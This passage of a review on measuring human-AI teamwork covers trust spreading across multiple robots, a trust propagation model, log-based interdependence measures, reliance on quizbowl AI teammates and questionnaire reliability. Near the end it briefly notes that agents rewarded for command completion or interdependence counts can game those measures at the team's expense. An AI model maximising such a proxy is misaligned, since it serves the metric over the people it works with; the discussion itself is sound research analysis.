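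For half of the participants, both robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes. These are the average results:

| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Joint inspections with the blue robot | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Joint inspections with the red robot | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

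Afterwards, people who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than those who had not (p < 0.01). The number of joint inspections did not differ significantly (4.4 and 4.9 out of a possible 5), so counting completed inspections would miss most of what went wrong. Messages nearly tripled, but many were probably repeated calls to robots that did not answer, so the increase is not a sign of greater reliance.

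Participants did more joint inspections with the blue robot, which usually set off in the same direction as they did and stayed closer to them. One participant thought the blue robot moved at half the speed of the red one, although the robots were identical and moved at similar speeds. Participants formed opinions about each robot, but Milivojevic and colleagues found that they also saw the two as a single system. Because both robots failed at the same time, the experiment can't show whether one robot's failure would have damaged trust in the other.

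Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want to estimate trust during a mission without interrupting it with a survey. They report that changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. The result is promising but preliminary, because the study had only 22 participants. It also doesn't show how much they trusted the robot they used less.

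### When one of several aids fails

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver may lose trust only in the cruise control (component-level trust), or also in the car's other automated systems (system-wide trust).

The difference affects how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who trust a robot's intelligence less leave it alone for shorter periods. Suppose one of three drones makes a mistake, and the operator starts leaving it alone for only 45 seconds at a time instead of 90. That drone now takes up 40% of the operator's time, and the three together take up 90%, which the operator can just manage. If the operator does the same with all three, the total is 120%, and some drones will have to wait.

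In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice tested the two kinds of trust with 36 people who monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid that warned of problems, and participants could follow or ignore its advice. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. According to Rice and colleagues, the results supported system-wide trust because an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

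With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system, so later experiments used more. Rice and colleagues describe one experiment with four gauges and another with eight, each with only one unreliable aid. Distrust still spread in both. With eight gauges, false alarms spread more distrust than missed problems did.

The size of a drop in trust matters as much as whether there is one. If seven aids are always right and one is right 70% of the time, the eight average 96%. Somebody who treated them as one system should therefore trust the seven good aids only slightly less, and a large drop would be much harder to justify.

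The effect sizes that Rice and colleagues report from their own experiments do not show whether trust fell mainly in the failed device or equally in all five. In the imagined flight, the failure of the oxygen masks accounted for 37% of the variation in trust that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The figure was 33% in a second experiment, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. Both figures combine trust in the failed device with trust in the four that worked. If trust in the failed device fell by 4 points and trust in each of the others by 0.25, the average loss would be 1 point, the same as if trust in all five had fallen by 1.

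People who reported stronger negative feelings when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices. These feelings explained 21% of the differences in lost trust between participants in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. Participants had no information about how reliable the other devices were, so some of their distrust may have been reasonable. For example, a passenger might take a faulty oxygen mask as a sign of poor maintenance throughout the aircraft.

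*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used a more realistic task, in which participants supervised four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those drones made no mistakes. They also checked the drones' decisions more often, spent more time on the checks and made more errors themselves. Extra checks on the inaccurate drone are sensible, so only extra checks on the other three are evidence that distrust has spread.

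Walliser and colleagues recommend training and carefully designed cues to help people judge each drone separately. Information about performance is apparently not enough by itself, since their participants already had it. Lopez investigates humanlike design as another remedy. In Moore and colleagues' experiment with a two-voiced robot, more people blamed only one voice when each voice seemed to control its own part of the body, which suggests why humanlike design might help.

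Judging each machine separately is less appropriate when the machines affect each other. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) re-examined system-wide trust in robot swarms whose members degrade. Robots in a swarm coordinate their actions, so a faulty one can make the rest less reliable. It may therefore be reasonable to trust the whole swarm less, as it may be with copies of one AI model.

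### Trust that passes between people

When several people share robots, somebody may form an opinion of a robot without ever working with it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, developed a mathematical model of this, called the trust inference and propagation model. It represents each person's trust in a robot as a balance of positive and negative experience:

expected trust = positive experience / (positive experience + negative experience)

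After a session with the robot, its successes add to the positive total and its failures add to the negative total. Each person has their own weights for successes and failures, so a failure can count for more than a success.

The model also includes what a teammate says. If the teammate trusts the robot more than the person does, the positive total grows by:

weight × trust in the teammate × (teammate's trust in the robot − own trust in the robot)

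If the teammate trusts it less, the negative total grows in the same way. Suppose Ana has 6 units of positive and 4 of negative experience with a drone, so her trust is 0.6. Ben then works with the drone and reports a trust of 0.9, which is 0.3 higher than Ana's. If Ana trusts Ben at 0.8 and the weight is 2, her positive total grows by 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48, and her trust rises to 6.48/10.48, or about 0.62. If she did not trust Ben at all, his report would have no effect.

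Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched images for threats with the help of two drones. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one of the drones, rated it and saw their teammate's rating of the other. They then rated the other drone and their teammate.

On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a model that included only direct experience. The difference was significant for both drones (p < .001), but the comparison favoured the fuller model because it had two more adjustable weights for each person and drone, and the researchers measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to set the weights. Predicting ratings in later sessions would be a stronger test.

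Participants also saw their teammate's rating just before giving their own, so some may have adjusted their rating towards it without changing their opinion of the drone.

In this model, one person's trust can affect another's, but a mistake by one drone doesn't affect trust in the other, so the model includes no system-wide trust. Researchers could add a weight for how much each drone's failures affect trust in the other, then check whether this improves predictions for new sessions. They could then measure how far each person's distrust spreads from one drone to the other, instead of classifying that person's trust as either system-wide or specific to each drone.

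### What a single trust score hides

Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, assume as a working hypothesis that trust in a whole system is limited by its weakest component. They propose an experiment with people and robots but report no results. If they are right, averaging the ratings for each agent would overstate trust in the team whenever one agent was rated much lower than the rest.

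Whether people *should* trust a team only as much as its weakest member depends on how its members rely on each other. Suppose three drones succeed independently 90%, 90% and 60% of the time. A mission that needs all three succeeds only 49% of the time, less often than the weakest drone alone. If any one of them is enough, the mission succeeds 99.6% of the time. Hunt and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that low trust in some members need not hold up a task that only the others carry out.

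In the warehouse example, an average hid the person's distrust of one agent. It can also hide whether a person distrusts the *right* agent. In this invented example, three operators each supervise four drones, and only drone D is faulty:

| Operator | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Drone D (faulty) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

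All three operators have the same average, and all might answer 4 if asked in a survey how much they trusted "the drones". Operator 1 would probably check every drone equally often. Operator 2 would concentrate on the faulty one, which makes the best use of limited attention. Operator 3 would waste time on drone A and miss drone D's mistakes.

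## What action logs and replays reveal

An action log can show which drones an operator checks, a detail lost in an average trust rating. It can also show whether team members used each other's work, which a score does not measure.

### From log to measure

To rebuild a session, researchers need a record of who did what and when, and of the state of the task before and after each action. Without the state, they might see that a cook reached for a plate but not whether there was one to take. If the task follows fixed rules, software can work out the later states from the first one and the logged actions, as long as the log also includes every random event, such as the arrival of an order. A complete log lets researchers replay the session and count things they had not planned to count.

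Here is an invented log from the simulated warehouse, with a person and two agents:

| Time | Member | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:02 | Agent A | Fetches a lamp | Lamp on packing table |
| 0:05 | Person | Fetches another lamp | Spare lamp on packing table |
| 0:09 | Agent B | Packs the first lamp | Lamp packed |
| 0:12 | Agent B | Ships the lamp | Order 1 filled |
| 0:14 | Agent A | Fetches a kettle | Kettle on packing table |
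| 0:17 | Person | Moves the kettle | Kettle on side shelf |
| 0:20 | Agent A | Moves the kettle back | Kettle on packing table |
| 0:24 | Agent B | Packs the kettle | Kettle packed |
| 0:27 | Agent B | Ships the kettle | Order 2 filled |

The team filled both orders, a perfect score. To find out what each member contributed, researchers mark the events that matter, which here could be the fetching, packing and shipping steps that led to a filled order. They then count how many each member took. Agent A took two useful steps, agent B took four and the person took none. The person took two of the nine actions, or 22%, but one was unnecessary and agent A had to undo the other.

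The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, such as the same session without the person. The agents would still have filled both orders, the second probably sooner. Deleting the person's lines from the log gives only a rough estimate, because the agents might have acted differently alone. Rerunning the agents alone from the same starting point would be better.

Share of work and idle time are the easiest things to measure from a log, but both depend on definitions. The person took 22% of all actions but 0% of the useful ones. The person took no action in the last ten seconds, but could have been waiting, thinking or watching for problems. In a turn-based game like CuisineWorld, researchers would have to count idle turns instead of seconds.

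### Answering and following teammates

A response rate is the share of a teammate's requests that a member acts on. Gao and colleagues studied agents that exchange commands with people in Honor of Kings. They found that general players acted on 73% of these agents' commands and top players on 79%. For agents that chose commands at random, the rates were 41% and 36%.

Players followed more than a third of the random agents' commands despite finding them unreasonable. Some of these responses were probably coincidences, since a player already on the way to the dragon will seem to obey a command to go there. The rates for random agents therefore give a rough baseline, and the gap of 32 to 43 percentage points is a better measure of the communicating agents' influence than the 73% and 79% are. The gap may still overstate that influence, because a sensible command is more likely to match what the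 player was going to do anyway.

A high response rate is also not always desirable. The communicating agents acted on 73% of top players' commands, close to the 75% rate among top players themselves, but on only 61% of general players' commands. The agents may have rejected more bad commands from general players.

In the study of agents that help with personal goals, Gao and colleagues measured how often an agent followed the player. In simulated matches, the unsuccessful agents that earned rewards whenever the player did well had the highest follow rate. The more successful helpful agents also followed the player more than ordinary agents did, but the researchers observed that most of this following was useful. The follow rate does not distinguish an agent that comes to help from one that tags along. A better measure might count only the times an agent followed the player and then helped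 in a fight or left a monster for the player.

### Whose action made another possible

*Who is Helping Whom?* measures teamwork more directly. It describes each action by its effects and its preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen. Two members' actions are interdependent if an effect of the first satisfies a precondition of the second. In Overcooked, for example, one player (the giver) puts an onion on the counter and the other (the receiver) picks it up.

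Some exchanges are pointless, so the researchers count an interdependence as constructive only if it meets two more conditions. The object must end up in the finished product, such as a soup that the team serves. It also must not move in a loop, which means that the giver must not get it back in the same state and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The warehouse log contains two constructive interdependencies, when agent B packs the lamp and the kettle that agent A put on the table. The person takes part in neither. The kettle's detour to the side shelf doesn't count because it is a loop.

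The researchers recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot study and 31 for the main one. Most had never played Overcooked. After a practice round, each played 16 rounds with AI partners trained with four methods (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP). All four methods trained agents with a variety of simulated partners and rewarded the agents mainly for completing the task.

The rounds took place in two kitchens. In one, either player could make soup alone, so cooperation was optional. In the other, the layout forced the players to pass things to each other. The table gives the averages for teams of one person and one agent:

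| Agent | Task reward, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependencies, optional | Task reward, cooperation required | Constructive interdependencies, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

Where cooperation was optional, teams with COLE earned more than three times as much reward as teams with FCP, but had only about one more constructive interdependence per round. Reward and constructive interdependence were weakly correlated in this kitchen (r = 0.19) and strongly correlated in the other (r = 0.81), where teams had to pass ingredients for every soup. That requirement partly explains the strong correlation, because making more soup takes more passes.

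The researchers also counted how often a person did something that the agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter. The agents ignored 70% to 98% of these actions where cooperation was optional, compared with 37% to 41% where it was required. But the log cannot show whether the person left the onion for the agent or only wanted to free their hands.

A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem, because the script always put onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive interdependencies with this partner, compared with 4.4 for full cooperation. It ignored 89% of the chances to cooperate, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero.

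After each round, the students rated six statements about the collaboration from 1 to 5. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the average rating was 3.33 for whether their partner responded to their attempts to work together and 3.31 for whether it tried to work with them. Both averages were significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3 (p = .003 and p = .006). The students reported some cooperation even though the logs from these rounds contained an average of only one or two constructive interdependencies.

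This mismatch is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. An average of 3.3 is only mild agreement, and the tests treated 169 ratings as independent although each student gave several. If ratings by the same person were correlated at 0.3, the first p-value would rise to about 0.06. The students may also have meant something broader by "working together". An agent that makes its own soup and stays out of the way helps the team, but the measure leaves out this kind of pooled work, as well as any onion still in the pot when time runs out.

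### Extending the measure to larger teams

The paper's appendix applies the measure to an imagined rescue team of firefighters and nurses. A firefighter can enable a nurse's work by finding a victim, handing over a medical kit or putting out a fire, which cuts the treatment time from 100 steps to 20. This worked example has no experimental results, but it shows that the method isn't limited to teams of two. The software has to compare the preconditions of each member's actions with the effects of everyone else's.

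A team with *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) possible combinations of giver and receiver, so a person with three agents has 12. A single total would hide which of them are active. This invented table counts constructive interdependencies in one session:

| Giver | Received by person | Received by A | Received by B | Received by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent A | 0 | – | 9 | 4 |
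| Agent B | 0 | 7 | – | 6 |
| Agent C | 2 | 5 | 3 | – |

The total of 37 interdependencies suggests a closely connected team, but the person took part in only three. If all 12 combinations were equally active, the person would have taken part in about 18. Researchers should report the person's row and column separately.

Overlapping work is a problem here too. If two firefighters spray the same fire, the log may credit whichever of them acted last.

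### Relying on two AI teammates

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, rather than saying that one trusts it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured reliance at two tournaments of Quizbowl, an academic trivia competition. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 games. Each team had up to three people and picked two AI teammates from a pool of agents, which totaled 16 across the two tournaments. The players knew the agents only by nickname and had to judge them by how well the agents played.

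On some questions, any person or agent could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut the team out of the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, so the log showed whether a team chose to rely on an agent before anyone saw its answer. The researchers estimated how many points each team would have earned with its agents left on. By that estimate, eight of the nine teams gained by muting, but 73% of the mutes came later than ideal. These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if a muted agent had not been there, or if an active one had not interrupted.

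On the other questions, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer. Only the final answer earned points. The log contains both answers, so researchers can compare them. The share of correct answers rose from 43% before the players saw the AI's suggestions to 82% after. At least one of the two agents was right 78% of the time, so the teams did slightly better than somebody who always knew which agent to follow.

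Gor and colleagues define two kinds of error:

under-reliance = wrong first answers that the team kept / wrong first answers when an agent had the right one

over-reliance = right first answers that the team abandoned / right first answers when at least one agent was wrong

These are the published rates, with the number of cases in brackets:

| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
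| All cases | 3.9% (998) | 1.7% (666) |
| The two AIs agreed with each other | 0.7% (417) | 0.0% (421) |
| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% (581) | 4.5% (245) |
| An AI supported the team's first answer | 64.5% (31) | 0.5% (604) |
| Neither AI supported it | 2.0% (967) | 12.9% (62) |

Both errors were more common when the agents disagreed. The effect was largest when a team's first answer was wrong, one agent supported it and the other had the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases, and those 20 make up about half of all the under-reliance in the table. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 47% to 79%, but even the lower figure is far above the 2% rate when neither agent supported the team.

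The paper also states that over-reliance rose above 10% when the agents agreed on a wrong answer, but the table shows 0%. The higher figure may refer to the last row, which covers cases where the team was right but neither agent supported it, whether or not the agents agreed with each other.

The case counts are also inconsistent. The two groups should not overlap, because no answer can be both right and wrong, but together they contain 1,664 answers from tournaments that recorded only 1,440. The over-reliance group also seems to include cases where both agents were right and could not have misled anyone. This would make over-reliance look rarer than it would be under the paper's definition. The comparison between situations is more informative than the overall rates.

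With several AI teammates, a person can also rely on the wrong one. A team that switches from one wrong answer to another counts as neither under-relying nor over-relying, because the first formula includes only teams that kept their answer. Gor and colleagues therefore also report how well teams chose between agents that disagreed. When the players did not know the answer, they picked the correct agent 83% of the time, and they improved over the course of the tournaments.

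### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two AIs is convincing evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two agents are each right on 70% of questions. If their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer. A copy of the first agent would always agree with it, so the copy's answers would add no information.

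| Relationship between the agents | How often they agree | How often a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 98% |
| The second repeats the first half the time | 75% | 79% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

The 16 quizbowl agents came from different developers but used a small set of underlying models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two agents with different nicknames could therefore share a model and its mistakes. These models are now outdated, so the agents' accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current AI is. Newer agents can also share a model, though.

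Gor and colleagues report that teams were right every time they changed their answer to one that both AIs agreed on. But the analysis included only questions where the team or at least one agent had the right answer, which makes the result less impressive. It left out cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer and the team had been wrong too, and shared mistakes do the most harm in those cases. Researchers could use the full log to check how often each pair of agents gives the same wrong answer, and tell players which pairs are least likely to do so.

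### Pupils and blinks

Some studies add physiological measurements to the log. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed. Ten teams had three people, and the other 12 had two people and "Alice", who controlled the speed. The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI, but she was an experimenter with a disguised voice.

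Teams with Alice, an AI speed pilot, passed through significantly fewer rings than all-human teams (p = .0001). Her human teammates pressed their controls more often than people in the same roles on all-human teams, while Alice pressed hers about as often as a human speed pilot. Teams with Alice also talked less. Trust in her rose significantly over three sessions, but her teams still did worse in the last session.

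Headsets recorded the participants' pupil size and blinks. People who worked with Alice generally had larger pupils around the time they passed a ring, which Qin and colleagues interpret as higher arousal. They also blinked more (p = .037), which the researchers take as a sign of lower engagement or higher mental load. These two explanations would call for opposite changes to a person's workload.

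The physiological data also can't show that believing Alice was an AI caused the difference. She was an expert, while the speed pilots in all-human teams were beginners, and she used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. If she flew faster or timed her moves differently, her teammates might have needed more corrections and found the task more stressful. The researchers also tested the teams with Alice in a second phase, after the all-human teams, so other changes between the phases could have contributed. A better comparison would randomly assign teams to work with the same expert, introduced either as a person or as an AI.

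These measurements could still help identify moments when a person is under strain. Researchers could check whether pupils widen after a particular agent acts or when several agents ask for help at once. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers would need to compare moments when the screen was equally bright.

### Intentions, labels and targets

A log records what people did, but often not why. In one quizbowl game, a team switched from an answer that one agent gave with 95% confidence to an answer that another gave with 80% confidence. The log alone might suggest that the players ignored the confidence scores or guessed. A recording showed that they preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the text of the question. Gor and colleagues had one of the researchers watch the recordings and note the reasons for such decisions. These notes add information but depend on that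 person's judgement.

Even simple labels can require judgement, as the NeoCITIES awareness score did. In the imagined rescue team, a nurse might briefly hand a medical kit to a colleague, then take it back to treat a victim. This exchange would count as useless under the rule against loops, so *Who is Helping Whom?* proposes a special label for objects handed over temporarily. Researchers should therefore write down their rules before looking at the results, and have two people label part of the log independently to see how often they agree.

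A measure can also stop being useful once agents learn to maximise it. Gao and colleagues trained agents to carry out commands in Honor of Kings by rewarding them for reaching the right place. Increasing this reward could push the completion rate close to 100%, but the agents then won far less often, partly because they followed commands that got them killed. The researchers chose a reward that gave a completion rate of 82%, close to the 80% that people achieve in the same time.

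The interdependence measure could have the same problem. In preliminary experiments, the researchers added a reward for constructive interdependencies to three of the Overcooked training methods. The number of these interdependencies rose, while the task reward stayed about the same. The agents may have learned to cooperate without slowing the team down, but the extra cooperation did not produce more soup. An agent could earn the reward by leaving every onion on the counter for its partner to carry, even when it was standing next to the pot. The rule against loops would not exclude this, because the onion never comes back to the first agent. To find out whether such agents are better teammates, researchers would have to test them with people and judge them by a measure they were not trained on, such as how long the person spends on unnecessary work.

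## What questionnaires about AI teammates measure

An action log can show that a person added almost nothing to a team's result, but researchers have to ask the person whether they minded. Questionnaires often combine questions about different things, so a high average could mean that the person had fun, felt needed or was simply pleased to have won.

### Seven things to ask about

The table lists seven things that surveys about AI teammates cover, each with a sample item and another possible reason for a favourable answer.

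| | Sample item | Another reason for a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How engaged were you, from 1 ("very distracted") to 7 ("very engaged")? | The game was stressful and took all the person's attention |
| Enjoyment | I enjoyed working with this team | The team won |
| Trust | "The [color] robot is trustworthy" | The robot was pleasant to work with |
| Perceived usefulness | "The advisor's recommendations improved our team score" | The team did well for other reasons |
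| Fluency | "The human-robot team with the [color] robot worked fluently together" | The members stayed out of each other's way |
| Workload | The interaction "does not impose too much additional burden on me" | The person had little to do |
| Felt contribution | "I contributed to achieving the common goal" | The person thinks well of their own efforts in general |

The enjoyment item is from the invented warehouse survey. The other items are real, and several come from studies discussed below. The workload item is from a survey of video game players in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026).

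People can enjoy working with one agent more but rate another as more useful. In *Natural Language Communication with a Teachable Agent* (2022), participants taught two AI agents, Alpha and Gamma, one at a time. They enjoyed Alpha more (3.61 versus 3.25 out of 5, p = .04), but rated the task with Gamma as more useful for their own learning (3.89 versus 3.46) and more effortful (3.71 versus 3.49, p = .02). A researcher who averaged enjoyment and usefulness would get 3.54 for Alpha and 3.57 for Gamma, and might conclude that people saw no difference between them.

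People's sense of their own contribution also has several parts. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (2026), in which people worked with several AI peers, has separate items for feeling in control, owning the outcome and being proud of it. Someone who directs three agents might feel fully in control of the result without feeling that it is their own.

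Survey items don't always match their headings. Under "trust", *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* has players rate whether game characters "can usually understand my expression and provide useful responses". This item covers both comprehension and usefulness, so a player who thought the characters understood everything but gave useless replies would not know how to answer.

Even when questionnaire items ask about distinct qualities, the answers may all reflect one general impression. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had 196 people complete tasks on a screen with three simulated robots, one at a time. One robot stuck to its plan, one adjusted after the person reached a target, and one predicted where the person was going. Participants rated each robot's fluency, contribution, trustworthiness,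 capability and perceptiveness. The more adaptive robots got higher ratings, and the gaps between robots were about the same on all five measures (p = .93 for a difference). The predictive robot may have been better in all five ways, but the ratings would look the same if people had based all five on how much they liked each robot.

### Where the items come from

Researchers have borrowed many items from older fields. Liu and colleagues based theirs on the roboticist Guy Hoffman's measures of fluency. Surveys of workload often use the NASA Task Load Index. The study with Alpha and Gamma measured effort and stress with the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a psychological questionnaire. Items about cohesion come from research on groups of people, and many about trust come from research on automation.

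Borrowed survey items make studies easier to compare, but they may not suit an AI teammate. The NeoCITIES survey, for example, included items on listening skills even though the agents could not send messages. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that trust surveys designed for people or for automation may miss what is specific to teams that contain both.

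### Why one item is weaker than a tested scale

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a survey uses five items about whether a game was fun to measure trust. People who agree with one item will tend to agree with the others, so the scale is reliable, but it isn't valid because the items are about fun rather than trust.

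Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary equally, it depends on the number of items and their average correlation with each other:

alpha = number of items × average correlation / (1 + (number of items − 1) × average correlation)

For three trust items with an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 1.5/2 = 0.75. With six such items, it rises to 0.86. For a single item, the same formula gives 0.5, so half of the variation in answers is noise from sources such as mood, misreading or wording.

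Noise also makes real relationships harder to detect. Suppose trust and team performance have a true correlation of 0.5 and researchers measure performance perfectly. They would see a correlation of about 0.35 with the single item and 0.46 with the six-item scale. To detect the relationship 80% of the time, they would need about 60 participants with the single item but only 34 with the scale.

With a single item, researchers also can't tell when a participant has misunderstood it. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the source of the engagement item above, used 7-point ratings of AI partners in Overcooked. For satisfaction, engagement and intelligence, 7 was the best rating. For trust, 1 meant "very trustworthy" and 7 "very untrustworthy". A participant used to giving good partners high numbers could easily report distrust by accident.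 In a scale with several trust items, that answer would contradict the others.

Many researchers nevertheless write their own questions. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) examined the raw data from 73 usability studies of computer systems. Only 12 of the 106 satisfaction measures were standard questionnaires. Where the data allowed a comparison, alpha averaged 0.81 for standard questionnaires and 0.74 for homegrown ones, one of which scored 0.21.

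### Two scales for cooperation with an AI

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduced two scales for people working with an AI partner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well the agent seemed to cooperate in one session. Its items cover features of a good partner from an earlier theory of joint work, such as making its intentions clear, being predictable and responding to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team. It has three items about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the person ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner ("The agent supported me"). Answers run from 1 to 6. A second version of each scale refers to a person instead of an agent, so researchers can compare AI partners with human ones.

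The researchers tested the scales with 409 people in three studies:

- 94 students played the card game Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. They played two games with each.
- 182 people recruited online checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One did only what the user wanted, one also added sources, one also simplified the text without being asked, and one failed to help with the facts.
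- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner. They completed only the cooperativity scale, because the planner does not have enough agency to count as a teammate.

The first version of the cooperativity scale had 15 items. Attig and colleagues removed one, about whether the agent realised that the two partners had different approaches, because it did not fit well with the rest and the Hanabi players were less confident about how to answer it.

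These are the average ratings from the Hanabi study:

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Team part | Self part | Partner part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Participants rated the learned agent clearly differently from the other two partners on both scales. Their ratings of the person and the rule-based agent differed only slightly, and the difference was significant for cooperativity (p = .021) but not for teaming perception as a whole. That difference may also partly reflect knowing which partner was a person, because the researchers told participants this after the games but before the survey.

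The next table shows the reliability of each part and its average correlation with how competent, warm and useful participants found their partner:

| | Alpha | Competence | Warmth | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | .93 | .74 | .57 | .53 |
| Team part | .91 | .66 | .56 | .51 |
| Self part | .55 | .37 | .37 | .26 |
| Partner part | .77 | .68 | .57 | .55 |

As Attig and colleagues expected, the strongest correlations were with competence. The correlations with usefulness were stronger than expected, and would probably have been higher still with a more reliable usefulness questionnaire (its alpha was about 0.7). Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, which tends to make ratings resemble each other.

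The two scales also overlap. In Hanabi, perceived cooperativity correlated at .76 to .83 with the team part. Allowing for noise in both, the true correlation could be around .84 to .91, so after a short game the two scales measure nearly the same thing. The correlation was lower with the chatbots (.63 to .73).

### The trouble with rating oneself

The part where people rate their own contribution is the weakest. Its Cronbach's alpha in the Hanabi study was between 0.37 and 0.50, and its average score barely changed with the partner people played with. Among people who played with the learned agent, those who found it less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (r = −.36).

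Attig and colleagues suggest that people may see themselves as cooperative regardless of what happens. Alternatively, the game may have limited how much people could differ, because Hanabi players have to cooperate on every turn. The part of the questionnaire about oneself was more reliable with the chatbots, where people could choose how much to do.

This weakness matters a great deal for larger teams. One of the main questions when people work with several agents is whether they still feel that they contribute, and only the self part of the two scales addresses it. Unlike a Hanabi player, a CuisineWorld player with three agents can have nothing useful to do, so the ratings might vary more. Researchers could check whether a player's rating falls when they take a smaller share of the useful steps in the log.

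Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare the ratings with task performance and errors. The learned agent probably made more mistakes with human partners, so its low ratings could reflect either its cooperation or the results.

### Adapting the scales to several agents

All three studies involved one partner at a time, so the scales have not been tested with several AI teammates. "The agent and I were a team" is ambiguous when there are three agents. The simplest change is to name each agent in the items, as Liu and colleagues did using each robot's colour. But the two scales have 23 items between them, so rating three agents on both would take 69 answers. Researchers would probably have to choose a few items and test the shorter scale.

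Separate ratings would also miss how the team works as a whole. A person could work well with each agent even though the agents often interfere with each other's work. The agents could also form an excellent team that doesn't need the person. The survey would need items such as "The agents worked well together" and "The team needed me".

Researchers could test the new version by making one agent faulty. If the scale works, that agent's ratings should fall the most. If all the ratings fall equally, either the items do not distinguish between agents or the participants have system-wide trust, meaning that they do not distinguish between agents themselves.

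Research on usability supports rating each agent separately. In *Component-Specific Usability Testing*, Brinkman, Haakma and Bouwhuis (2008) combined six experiments that compared different versions of one part of a system. Measures of that part were on average better at detecting differences than measures of the whole system, so a study could use fewer participants. The same should be true of agents, because if one of three agents improves by one point and the others stay the same, the average rating rises by only a third of a point.

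Averaging ratings across a team's human members can also hide disagreement. Suppose the three people on one team rate their agent 4, 4 and 4 on a 6-point scale, and the three on another rate theirs 6, 5 and 1. Both averages are 4, but on the second team the one who gave the 1 may redo everything the agent does while the other two never check its work. Researchers should report how much members disagree before averaging their ratings.

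### Do people rate the agent or the result?

Two studies from 2025 looked at whether ratings depend on how well the team did. In the first, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 people each play chess with one AI partner. On each turn, one partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the person decided who did what. Thirteen people won, four lost and four drew. The players then rated their AI partner on four scales from 0 to 6.

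Winners' trust averaged 3.36, compared with 2.44 for everyone else. These are the differences on all four scales:

| Scale | Winners' advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (agreement with the AI's moves) | 0.76 | .056 |
| Trust | 0.92 | .117 |
| Cohesion | 0.88 | .025 |
| Satisfaction | 0.97 | .220 |

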